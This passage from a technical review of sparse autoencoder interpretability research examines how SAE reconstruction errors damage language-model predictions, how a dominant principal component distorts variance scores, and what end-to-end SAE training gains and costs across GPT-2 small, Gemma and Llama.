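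To see how large this effect could be, suppose the model responds equally to $m$ of its $d$ directions and not at all to the others. On average, a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of isotropic noise lies in those $m$ directions. If an SAE error lies entirely in them, then under the quadratic approximation its KL divergence is $d/m$ times that of isotropic noise of the same length. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, a ratio of 2.2 requires $m$ to be about 350, and a ratio of 4.5 requires about 170.

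Those numbers are plausible, since the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, between 2% and 17% of the dimension, would allow ratios of roughly 6 to 50. If this argument is right, the SAE errors partly avoided the sensitive directions, although the quadratic formula is unreliable for errors of this size.

Another reply interpreted the result as evidence in favour of SAEs. Later layers may respond to an activation's components along particular feature directions, but only when those components are large enough. A random error vector would be nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it would change each component only slightly. An error built from the correct feature directions would be concentrated in a few components and could make them large enough to affect later layers. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong values would then look worse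 than random noise. However, this explanation fits poorly with the test of 500 random points, because it implies that reconstructions should almost always do unusually heavy damage, and many of them did close to average damage.

### Noise that resembles real activations

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim research report by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), repeated the comparison with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. This noise is large in directions where the activations vary a lot and small where they hardly vary. The experiments changed the activation near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last position of ten-token texts. Isotropic directions affected the output far less than directions towards the covariance-matched points, as the critics had supposed.

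In the same experiments, an error's length did not consistently predict its effect on the KL divergence, even when its direction stayed fixed. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but the KL divergence began to rise immediately when the rotation started from an artificial activation drawn from the normal distribution.

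These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, are probably the stable regions described earlier. Halving an error that already lies within a plateau barely changes the model's predictions, while halving one that reaches just past the edge may remove nearly all of its effect on them.

Heimersheim and Mendel suspected that plateaus come from error correction. A model that stores many features in superposition has to stop small amounts of interference from building up, so its later layers should suppress small disturbances. A commenter objected that superposition is not needed to explain the results, since any model that gives similar answers to similar texts will be flat around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations, but answered that the objection did not explain how the network stays flat. Changes at the second layer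 had shown a difference between directions towards real activations and random directions, but changes at the last layer had not, so the layers in between seem to produce the flatness.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether artificial activations assembled from SAE latents are as stable as real ones. The artificial activations behaved more like real ones when their latents matched the statistical and geometric properties of those found in real activations, but they still lacked the plateaus. So the set of active latents and their strengths seems to leave out something that affects how the model responds.

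### Did the excess damage disappear?

Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a covariance-matched random point. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Heimersheim identified a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation $x$ to another point $y$ is $y - x$, which contains $-x$, so moving along it removes the original activation as well as adding something new. An SAE's error doesn't necessarily remove the original activation.

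Their new baseline is the difference between two unrelated vectors, $y_1 - y_2$, neither of which is the original activation $x$. In one version both vectors are covariance-matched random points, and in the other both are real activations from other texts. Directions containing $-x$ changed the output more than the new ones did. Without $-x$, the real and random versions had nearly the same effect, so most of the apparent importance of real activations had come from subtracting the original. Heimersheim later added a note to the interim report saying he had become less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

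Lee and Heimersheim repeated the original SAE comparison, again with about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that reconstructions changed GPT-2 small's predictions much more than isotropic noise at the same distance. Most of this excess disappeared with the improved baselines, whose average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. At other layers the match varied considerably, and they had no explanation for this.

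This weakens the claim that SAE errors are abnormally harmful, but ℓ2 error still doesn't reliably measure damage. The reconstruction changed the predictions two to four times as much as the isotropic point did, even though both had the same ℓ2 error. The newer baseline shows only that an ordinary SAE's error does about as much harm as other errors with the shape of real activations. An SAE could still do much less harm by placing its errors in directions that have little effect on the predictions.

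End-to-end SAEs show that this is possible. In the measurements along SAE error directions described earlier, Lee and Heimersheim found that KL divergence grew with error length for conventionally trained SAEs much as it did for covariance-matched noise. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low until the error was about 50 units long, then rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average, so the errors of these SAEs lay in directions where an activation could move more than half that distance with little effect on the output. During training, the errors occurred only at their original length, which may explain the sharp rise.

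In a second test, Lee and Heimersheim took latents that were inactive in a text and added their decoder directions to the activation. At an L0 of about 30, latents from purely end-to-end training affected the output least. Conventional latents also affected it more than those from a variant of end-to-end training that penalises differences at later layers, at least for small additions. Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end latents to have more effect than conventional ones, because end-to-end training is meant to find the directions that matter for predictions. In all three kinds of SAE, latents from sparser SAEs had a larger effect.

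They suggested that the end-to-end directions might be spread more evenly over the activation space, which would make them more like isotropic noise. They also doubted that matching the SAEs by L0 was fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. The test switched latents on in texts where they would not normally be active, and a latent could have a large effect in its usual contexts but little elsewhere.

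### Do different parts of the error do different amounts of damage?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split each SAE error vector into two parts, whereas comparisons with noise use the whole vector. They fitted a matrix that predicts the error from the original activation, and called the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

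A missing latent can make part of the error predictable by a matrix. Suppose the model represents some quantity along a unit vector $v$, and the SAE has no latent for it. The reconstruction then always lacks the component of $x$ along $v$, which is $(v^\top x)\,v$. This component is linear in $x$, so the fitted matrix can recover it. Shrinkage is linear too, but it would produce an error parallel to $x$. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, so shrinkage can't account for all of the predictable error.

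Engels and colleagues studied publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix to predict each SAE's error vectors from the model's activations, using 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and testing it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens. SAE errors are therefore much more regular than random noise.

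To measure the damage from each part, Engels and colleagues spliced in the reconstruction with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back. They then measured how much this reduced the increase in CE loss caused by the plain reconstruction. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both parts contributed roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part perhaps contributed slightly more than its size would suggest.

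This is good evidence that the ℓ2 error is a rough guide to the damage. If the damage had come mainly from a small component of one special kind, the test could have revealed it. But each of the two parts combines errors in many directions, so differences in sensitivity between those directions can average out. The fitted matrix also minimises Euclidean error, so the split ignores what the model is sensitive to. Splitting the error by its effect on the output might still reveal a small part that causes most of the damage.

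The split also helps predict whether larger dictionaries will eventually eliminate the problem. At fixed L0, the nonlinear error at the middle layers stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, and only the linear error shrank. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. They concluded that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn.

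Choosing the latents more carefully did not help much either. Replacing the encoder with a search procedure that picks the active latents separately for each activation reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. Gao and colleagues had also found that their scaling laws for ℓ2 error fitted much better with a constant term, which represents error that larger dictionaries do not remove. If these trends continue, a sparse SAE will always leave a sizeable error.

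### One direction can hide the error in all the others

The fraction of variance explained can make a reconstruction look much better than it is when one direction dominates, as it did for Qwen-2.5-7B in the earlier example. Delisle and Tan calculate how much error it hides.

Let PC1, the first principal component, be the direction in which the activations vary most, and let $w_1$ be its share of their total variance. If $w_1$ is 0.97, for example, then 97% of the variance lies along that one direction and 3% is spread over all the others. Writing FVU for the fraction of variance unexplained, the total score is a weighted average:

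$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly when it dominates, so the first term is close to zero. Dividing by $1-w_1$ then gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1} .$$

At the middle layer of GPT-2 small, $w_1$ is 0.9685, so out of every 10,000 units of variance, 9,685 lie along PC1 and 315 lie in the other 767 directions. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained there recovered PC1 and left about 44 of the 315 units unexplained. The error is 0.44% of the total variance, so the SAEs appear to explain 99.56%, but it is 14% of the variance outside PC1. The second percentage is about 32 times the first, a factor of $1/(1-0.9685)$. The approximation held to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked.

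The large values behind PC1 occur on a few tokens, often including the first one in a text. Early feed-forward layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from later positions almost regardless of their content. Leaving out the first position reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but PC1 still accounted for 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

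The model's predictions depend on this direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the contribution that 141 latents made along PC1 raised the loss by 6.1 nats. An SAE should therefore reconstruct this direction, but doing so gives a high variance score even if the SAE reconstructs the other directions poorly.

The total score can therefore rank models in the wrong order. All the SAEs in this table had 64 active latents and a dictionary four times the size of the activation vector:

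| Model | $w_1$ | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Increase in CE loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Scored on total variance, the SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B looks about 180 times better than the one for Gemma-2-9B, but splicing it into its model raised the loss more. Scoring on the variance outside PC1 ranks these two correctly but fails for Pythia-70M, which has the smallest error outside PC1 and the largest increase in loss in the table. Removing PC1 corrects one distortion in the score, which is still an ℓ2 error.

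Some published SAEs avoid the distortion through their preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every activation to the same length, which stops a few very large ones from dominating. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total figure on raw activations, but 1.03 times on rescaled ones. Gao and colleagues used rescaled activations to find their power law, so PC1 is unlikely to have distorted it much. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the median ratio was 98.8. It fell to about 1.03 at the layers tested after Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

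On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE also used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the PC1 component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In all nine models they tested, this lowered both the ℓ2 error outside PC1 and the increase in CE loss, so a lower ℓ2 error did go with less damage to predictions when two SAEs for the same model differed only in this step.

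The size of the improvement is much harder to predict. In Pythia-1.4B, the error outside PC1 fell by only 1.6%, while the increase in loss fell by 10.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two fell by 4.9% and 3.2%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B by 34% and 44%. Small differences deserve little weight, because the loss measurements come from one training run per model and the modified SAEs carry PC1 as an extra coefficient.

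Whitening, another way of handling PC1, rescales the activations before training so that they vary about equally in every direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% but raised the total ℓ2 error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, so which SAE looks better depends on which error is used to compare them.

Massive activations can also distort measurements based on the model's predictions. A TopK SAE may rebuild PC1 from several latents whose components in other directions cancel. Removing one of these latents upsets the cancellation, so the loss jumps and the latent appears very important. In GPT-2 small, only about 5% of the 50 latents ranked most important by CE loss in one training run had a close match in another run, compared with 47% of all latents. Ranking by KL divergence gave nearly the same result. Excluding the first position of each text from the ranking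 raised the match rate for the top 50 to 70% with CE loss and 80% with KL divergence, without retraining.

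## How does end-to-end training work, and what does it gain?

End-to-end training uses the splicing test to train the SAE. Braun and colleagues insert the SAE into the language model during the SAE's training and adjust the SAE according to how much each reconstruction changes the model's predictions.

In each training step, the language model first runs normally on a text, producing the original distribution $P$ over the next token at every position. In a second run, the SAE encodes and decodes the activation at its layer, and the remaining layers run on this reconstruction to produce the distribution $Q$. The loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions plus a sparsity penalty. Backpropagation through the later layers computes how each of the SAE's weights affects the loss, and the optimiser changes those weights slightly to reduce it, while the language model's weights stay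 frozen.

Freezing the language model's weights matters for interpretation. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Codebook Features* by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), which also trained sparse dictionaries end to end. To get adequate performance, Tamkin and colleagues had to train the model's weights along with the dictionary, so their dictionary describes the altered model rather than the original.

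### What the SAE learns from each error

Local training, the usual method, uses only the ℓ2 error at the SAE's own layer. The derivative of that error with respect to the reconstruction is $2(\hat{h} - h)$, so each step pushes the reconstruction straight towards the original activation. For the KL divergence with $P$ as the reference, the derivative is

$$\hat{J}^\top (q - p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the original and spliced probabilities written as vectors, and $\hat{J}$ is the Jacobian of the logits at the reconstruction. For a small error $\delta$, this is approximately $G\delta$, the error multiplied by the predictive metric. End-to-end training therefore takes the metric into account without anyone having to compute it. For large errors, it uses the actual change in the probabilities, so it does not depend on the quadratic approximation.

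The earlier model with two output tokens shows the difference. The logit of its first token is $2h_1$, and $h_2$ has no effect. Suppose the activation is $(0, 0)$ and the SAE returns $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The derivative of the ℓ2 error is $(-1, 1)$, so training corrects both coordinates equally. The probability of the first token has fallen from 0.5 to 0.269, and the derivative of the KL divergence is $(-0.46, 0)$, so training on it corrects only the first coordinate. If the activation is $(2, 0)$ and the SAE makes the same error, the ℓ2 derivative is still $(-1, 1)$, but the KL derivative shrinks to $(-0.06, 0)$ because the prediction barely changes.

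A latent that only improves the reconstruction of the second coordinate would lower the ℓ2 loss. It would not lower the KL loss, and activating it would still increase the sparsity penalty, so training with the KL loss pushes its activation towards zero. More of the limited number of active latents can then represent information that affects the predictions.

In a transformer, the derivative at one position includes effects on predictions at later positions, so the loss also penalises dropping information that the model uses only later, such as the profession in the biography example.

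### The three losses

Braun and colleagues compare three kinds of SAE. Let $h_l$ be the activation at the SAE's layer $l$, $\hat{h}_l$ its reconstruction and $c$ the sparse code. For a later layer $k$, let $h_k$ be the activation in the original run and $\hat{h}_k$ the activation in the spliced run. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|h_l - \hat{h}_l\|_2^2 + \phi\,\|c\|_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|c\|_1,$$

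$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|c\|_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|h_k - \hat{h}_k\|_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\phi$ is a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the activation's dimension. All three kinds of SAE use ReLU encoders, the L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one.

Neither end-to-end loss contains an ℓ2 term at the SAE's own layer. The sum in the third loss, called the downstream reconstruction loss, starts at the next layer, so the SAE can still discard anything at layer $l$ that the later layers don't use. Braun and colleagues added this sum because an SAE trained on the KL divergence alone might produce the right predictions through a different computation from the original model's. They acknowledge that the sum could also lead the SAE to keep some information that doesn't matter for the output, since it measures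 errors at the later layers by Euclidean distance.

The third loss also needs more tuning. Braun and colleagues set $\beta_l$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and halved the KL term in their code. They did not search widely for the best weights or test a version with an ℓ2 term at the SAE's own layer, so other combinations may work better.

### Results on GPT-2 small

In their main experiments, Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens of web text. They varied $\lambda$ to get SAEs with different values of L0. They chose the architecture and training settings to suit local SAEs and then reused them for the end-to-end ones, so any bias from these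 choices should have favoured the local SAEs.

This table compares SAEs that cause similar increases in CE loss. A latent counts as live if it activated at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | CE loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
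| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end + downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The cleanest comparison is at layer 6, where the local SAE used 2.5 times as many active latents as the purely end-to-end one for the same loss. The losses are less closely matched at the other layers. At layer 10, for example, the SAE trained with the downstream loss used fewer than half as many active latents as the local one, but its increase in CE loss was 18% larger.

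At the same L0, the CE loss increase at layer 6 for each kind of end-to-end SAE was less than 45% of the increase for local SAEs. Braun and colleagues calculated this by interpolating between their runs for L0 values from 50 to 300. Below about 50 active latents, the loss starts to rise steeply, and an L0 much above 300 would compress the 768 dimensions poorly.

Some individual runs had similar L0 values, including a few below that range. The next table gives their CE loss increases in nats, with L0 in brackets.

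| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end + downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.125 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

End-to-end training cut the increase by 57% at layers 2 and 6, and by 35% at layer 10. The layer 10 reduction would be somewhat larger at equal sparsity, because the end-to-end SAE there had fewer active latents. A smaller gain near the output would still fit Picozzi's finding that the predictive metric's advantage over Euclidean distance shrinks with depth.

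The results for live latents are less clear. End-to-end SAEs had fewer of them at a similar CE loss increase, but not always at a similar L0. In the L0 comparison, the purely end-to-end SAEs had 20,000 live latents at layer 2, against 18,000 for the local SAE, and 25,000 against 21,000 at layer 6. Raising the learning rate also reduced the number of live latents for all three kinds of SAE, and up to a point this had little effect on the trade-off between L0 and CE loss. Runs with larger gradients tended to have fewer live latents, and the downstream loss produced by far the largest gradients at layers 2 and 6. Where end-to-end SAEs had fewer live latents, the training setup may therefore be part of the reason.

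### Is the gain real?

Braun and colleagues trained the SAEs on the KL divergence and then judged them by CE loss, which is closely related, so an improvement was to be expected. They raise this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They answer that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This justifies the choice of target, but a good splicing score is still no evidence that the latents are meaningful.

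Training end-to-end instead of on ℓ2 error removed more than half the damage to the model's predictions at the same L0. The size of this improvement is more informative than its direction, because it shows that ℓ2 training had lost a significant part of what mattered for the predictions.

To check whether local SAEs would catch up with more training or more latents, Braun and colleagues doubled the training data to 800,000 sequences and, in separate runs, increased the dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 latents. Neither change noticeably improved the local SAEs' trade-off between L0 and CE loss. At layer 6, a local SAE would have taken about 9.5 hours to train on the doubled data, not much less than the 11 hours 20 minutes for an end-to-end SAE on the original data, so the extra computing time explains little of the gap between local and end-to-end SAEs. Purely end-to-end SAEs continued to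 improve slightly up to 800,000 sequences, while those with the downstream loss stopped improving at about 400,000.

The improvement also appeared with a second random seed and in TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The claims in the abstract are the same in the NeurIPS proceedings as in the preprint. However, all the local SAEs in these experiments used ReLU and the L1 penalty. TopK SAEs already damage the predictions less at the same ℓ2 error, so the advantage of end-to-end training over a better local SAE could be smaller.

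### Why it costs more

On a single A100 GPU, end-to-end training took between 1.9 and 3.3 times as long as local training:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end + downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min |

The paper rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times, and the conference slides give 2.5. The gap is widest at layer 2 because training a local SAE there uses only the first few layers of the model, while training an end-to-end SAE requires a forward and a backward pass through nearly all of it. The downstream loss adds almost no time, since the spliced run already computes the later activations.

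These ratios may be higher for larger models. An SAE with 46,080 latents has about 71 million weights, more than half as many as GPT-2 small, so training the SAE takes a large part of the compute under either method. If the language model is much larger than the SAE, the extra passes through the model in end-to-end training take up most of the time.

Local training can also save computation because researchers can store a layer's activations once and use them to train many SAEs with different sizes or sparsity penalties. End-to-end training has to run the later layers again at every step, because their output depends on the SAE's current reconstruction. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates the difference for six SAEs at a model's middle layer. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which take about four times as much computation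 as the single forward pass in local training. Local training can also stop that pass halfway through the model, which saves another factor of two, and all six local SAEs can share the same activations. Collecting activations for end-to-end training could therefore take up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$ times as much computation, though the computation needed to update the SAEs themselves does not grow by that factor.

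Another advantage of stored activations is that researchers can shuffle them, so each batch for a local SAE can mix tokens from thousands of unrelated texts. End-to-end training needs whole sequences in their original order, because attention at later positions depends on the earlier ones. The activations in a batch are then strongly correlated, and Karvonen cites earlier evidence that shuffling improves SAEs.

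Braun and colleagues suggest a few ways to reduce the compute needed for end-to-end training, such as starting from a trained local SAE, using fewer sequences or a smaller dictionary, or training SAEs at several layers at once.

### Larger models and stronger local SAEs

Two studies from 2025 trained end-to-end SAEs from scratch on larger models, and both used TopK, so neither end-to-end nor local training involved an L1 penalty. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The dictionaries had 18,432 and 16,384 latents, and training used 2 billion tokens for Gemma and 4 billion for Llama. The end-to-end loss was the KL divergence alone. They recorded how many hours each method took to bring the spliced model's CE loss down to a given level:

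| Model | CE loss (nats) | Local | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 59 h | 37 h |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.59 | not reached | 79 h |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | not reached | 243 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | not reached | 96 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | not reached | 156 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 h |

The end-to-end SAEs reached losses that the local ones never did, so the advantage does not depend on ReLU and the L1 penalty. On Gemma, end-to-end training also reached a loss of 2.60 nats sooner, although each step took more computation. Lowering the loss from 2.60 to 2.57 took more than 200 additional hours. These are total losses, not increases over the original model's loss, so they can't be compared directly with the 45% figure for GPT-2 small.

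End-to-end training might do better than the table's results, because the runs may not have converged even after more than a week, and Chen and colleagues used the learning rate Gao and colleagues recommended without tuning it. They propose instead to leave a local SAE unchanged and train small additions to the language model's weights around it. This reached a loss of 2.57 nats on Gemma in 12 hours, but like the method of Tamkin and colleagues, it changes the model under study. On Llama, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than this method.

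Karvonen's results are less favourable. He trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. Each had about 65,000 latents, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active at a time. He also trained one smaller SAE on Pythia-160M. His end-to-end loss combines the KL divergence with the ℓ2 error at the SAE's own layer, and rescales the KL term in every batch so that the two contribute equally. He attributes this combination to Braun and colleagues, but their ℓ2 terms apply only to later layers. His experiments therefore test a compromise between local and end-to-end training.

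With 160 active latents, training on the ℓ2 error alone did as well as this combined loss or slightly better. Karvonen suggests that the simpler objective may be sufficient when the SAE can use many latents. This is plausible, because an SAE that discards less information has less to gain from choosing what to keep. But on GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a large advantage for end-to-end training up to an L0 of 300, even though that model's residual stream has only a third as many dimensions as Gemma's. The number of active latents therefore can't be the whole explanation.

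The training setup may also have mattered. For a fair comparison, Karvonen gave both methods the same text in the same order, one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so the local SAEs lost the benefit of shuffling. This should have favored end-to-end training, yet it still had no advantage at 160 active latents. He also used the same learning rate for both methods, though a different one might have suited the combined loss better. Ordinary ℓ2 training followed by a short stage with the combined loss matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but did worse at 20.

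## Which features does end-to-end training learn, and does the model still compute in the same way?

Braun and colleagues examined the three layer-6 SAEs with similar CE loss increases to find out what end-to-end SAEs represent and how the later layers use their reconstructions. The three are the local SAE, the purely end-to-end SAE, and the SAE with the downstream reconstruction loss (the "downstream SAE").

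### Less feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, one general latent is often replaced by several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The ℓ2 loss favors splitting even when the finer distinctions don't affect the model's predictions. Suppose the activation on the word "by" is $u+v$ in one kind of phrase and $u-v$ in another, where $u$ has length 1 and $v$ is perpendicular to it with length 0.3. A single latent along $u$ leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each "by". Two latents, one for each kind of phrase, leave no error, with still only one active per token. If $v$ has no effect on the predictions, splitting doesn't reduce the KL divergence.

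The two split latents in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.83, so a dictionary with a lot of splitting should contain many directions with close neighbours. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. On average, it was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the purely end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE. Both differences were many times larger than their statistical uncertainty, and the three types ranked in the same order in almost all runs at the other layers. Local SAEs also had more live latents, but that doesn't explain the difference, because within each type the SAEs with fewer live latents had more similar directions.

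Low cosine similarity can also hide duplicates. In the earlier model with two output tokens, only the first coordinate affected the predictions, so latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ would have the same effect on them despite a cosine similarity of −0.28. The KL loss doesn't penalise the useless second coordinate. The L1 penalty does so indirectly, because a latent with part of its length in that coordinate needs a larger activation for the same effect, but some of this variation may remain. The downstream loss also penalises such components when the residual stream carries them to later layers. The difference of 0.04 is therefore safer evidence of reduced splitting than the difference of 0.166.

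Braun and colleagues also plotted the local and downstream dictionaries with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together when it places vectors on a plane, and read through the latents in regions that looked interesting. In one region, 20 downstream latents each responded most strongly to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while 31 local latents responded to narrower contexts, such as "led by", "killed by", "Posted by" and "step-by-step". The pattern was similar for "at", with 11 latents in the downstream SAE and 19 in the local one. Another region held 67 local latents and only 3 downstream ones, all of which seemed to raise the probability of words that open a new sentence, such as "Moreover". One local latent did this after full stops in technical text and another after full stops in recipes.

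The counts for "by" and "at" are weak evidence of splitting, because the local SAE had about 1.7 times as many live latents overall. The narrower contexts are better evidence. In one region the pattern reversed, with 48 downstream latents and 2 local ones responding mostly to the marker between documents. The "by" example also doesn't show whether the downstream SAE lost the distinction between "led by" and "killed by" or represented it with a second latent active on the same token.

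### A direction that took up 593 latents

The clearest case of wasted capacity is in layer 10, where one region of the map contained 593 local latents and only 2 downstream ones. The latents shared no obvious theme, but their decoder directions all pointed partly away from the first principal component of the activations. That component has almost exactly the same direction as the massive activation at the first position of each text.

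For the downstream SAE, the correlation between the original and reconstructed components along this direction was 0.996 at the first position. At all later positions it was 0.262, much lower than for the local SAE.

To test whether this loss mattered, Braun and colleagues changed the original activations directly, without an SAE. At every position after the first, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from a later position in a different text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01 nats, the lowest for any of the first 30 principal components. The exact value of this component at later positions therefore has almost no effect on the model's predictions. The local SAE still reproduced it accurately, because inaccuracy there would increase the ℓ2 error.

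This is a real counterpart of the component $a$ in the earlier example, which varied a lot but hardly affected the output. However, the replacement values came from other ordinary positions, so the test shows only that swapping one typical value for another hardly changes the output. An unusual value might still have a larger effect. The 593 latents saved are also under 2% of the 33,000 that were live in the local SAE, so most of the difference between the two dictionaries must have other causes.

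The downstream loss also had a much smaller weight at this layer than at the other two. A larger weight might have made the SAE keep the component, since this loss also penalises errors that don't affect the output.

### Why many reconstructions give the same output

An SAE can discard information the model doesn't use and leave the computation intact. It can also preserve the model's predictions by making the later layers do something they don't normally do. For example, Braun and colleagues describe a latent that uses a transformation in a later layer which the original model never uses, or uses for another purpose. A researcher who studied that latent would learn about the model with the SAE inserted and could draw false conclusions about the original.

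Suppose a model can predict the next word by recalling a fact or by copying a word from earlier in the text. The coordinate $h_1$ holds the evidence from recall, $h_2$ holds the evidence from copying, and the word's logit is $h_1 + h_2$. If the activation is $(2, 0)$, the model is recalling. The reconstructions $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-3, 5)$ all give a logit of 2 and a KL divergence of zero. If the SAE returned $(0, 2)$, its active latents would indicate that the model had copied the word.

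Real models give an SAE less freedom than this, because one encoder and one decoder have to serve every text, and the loss also counts predictions at later positions, where the two kinds of evidence might have different effects. But the outputs only need to match approximately, and GPT-2 small's predictions are insensitive to many directions, so a reconstruction can be far from the original activation along those directions and have almost no effect on the predictions. Nonlinear layers add more freedom, because activations that are far apart can lead to the same output.

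Karvonen took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 80 active latents and trained it further in two ways, once on the KL divergence alone and once on the KL divergence and the ℓ2 error together. The validation loss was virtually the same, but the ℓ2 error on the training data was significantly worse without the ℓ2 term. Both runs started from the same SAE, so this difference came from the training loss. Karvonen attributes it to "multiple plausible activation paths" through the model.

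### What the later layers receive

Braun and colleagues compared a purely end-to-end SAE with a local SAE at layer 6. The two damaged the model's predictions equally, but the end-to-end SAE caused a much larger ℓ2 error at every later layer. The same was true of the SAEs at layers 2 and 10. They conclude that the activations take a different path through the network with the end-to-end SAE, which may allow the model to compute its predictions differently.

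The conclusion is plausible, but the ℓ2 error at later layers is an imperfect test of it. Suppose the SAE makes an error in a direction that no later layer uses. The residual stream carries this error unchanged from layer 6 to layer 11, where it adds just as much to the ℓ2 error, even though every attention and feed-forward block has done exactly what it does in the original model. The measure therefore includes both harmless errors and real changes in computation, and the ℓ2 loss at the SAE's own layer is a poor guide for the same reason. Comparing what each block adds to the residual stream with what it adds in the original model would separate the two.

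Part of the error comes from the reconstruction differing in length from the original activation. The table gives the average ratio of reconstructed to original length for the SAEs with similar CE loss increases, over all positions after the first.

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end + downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
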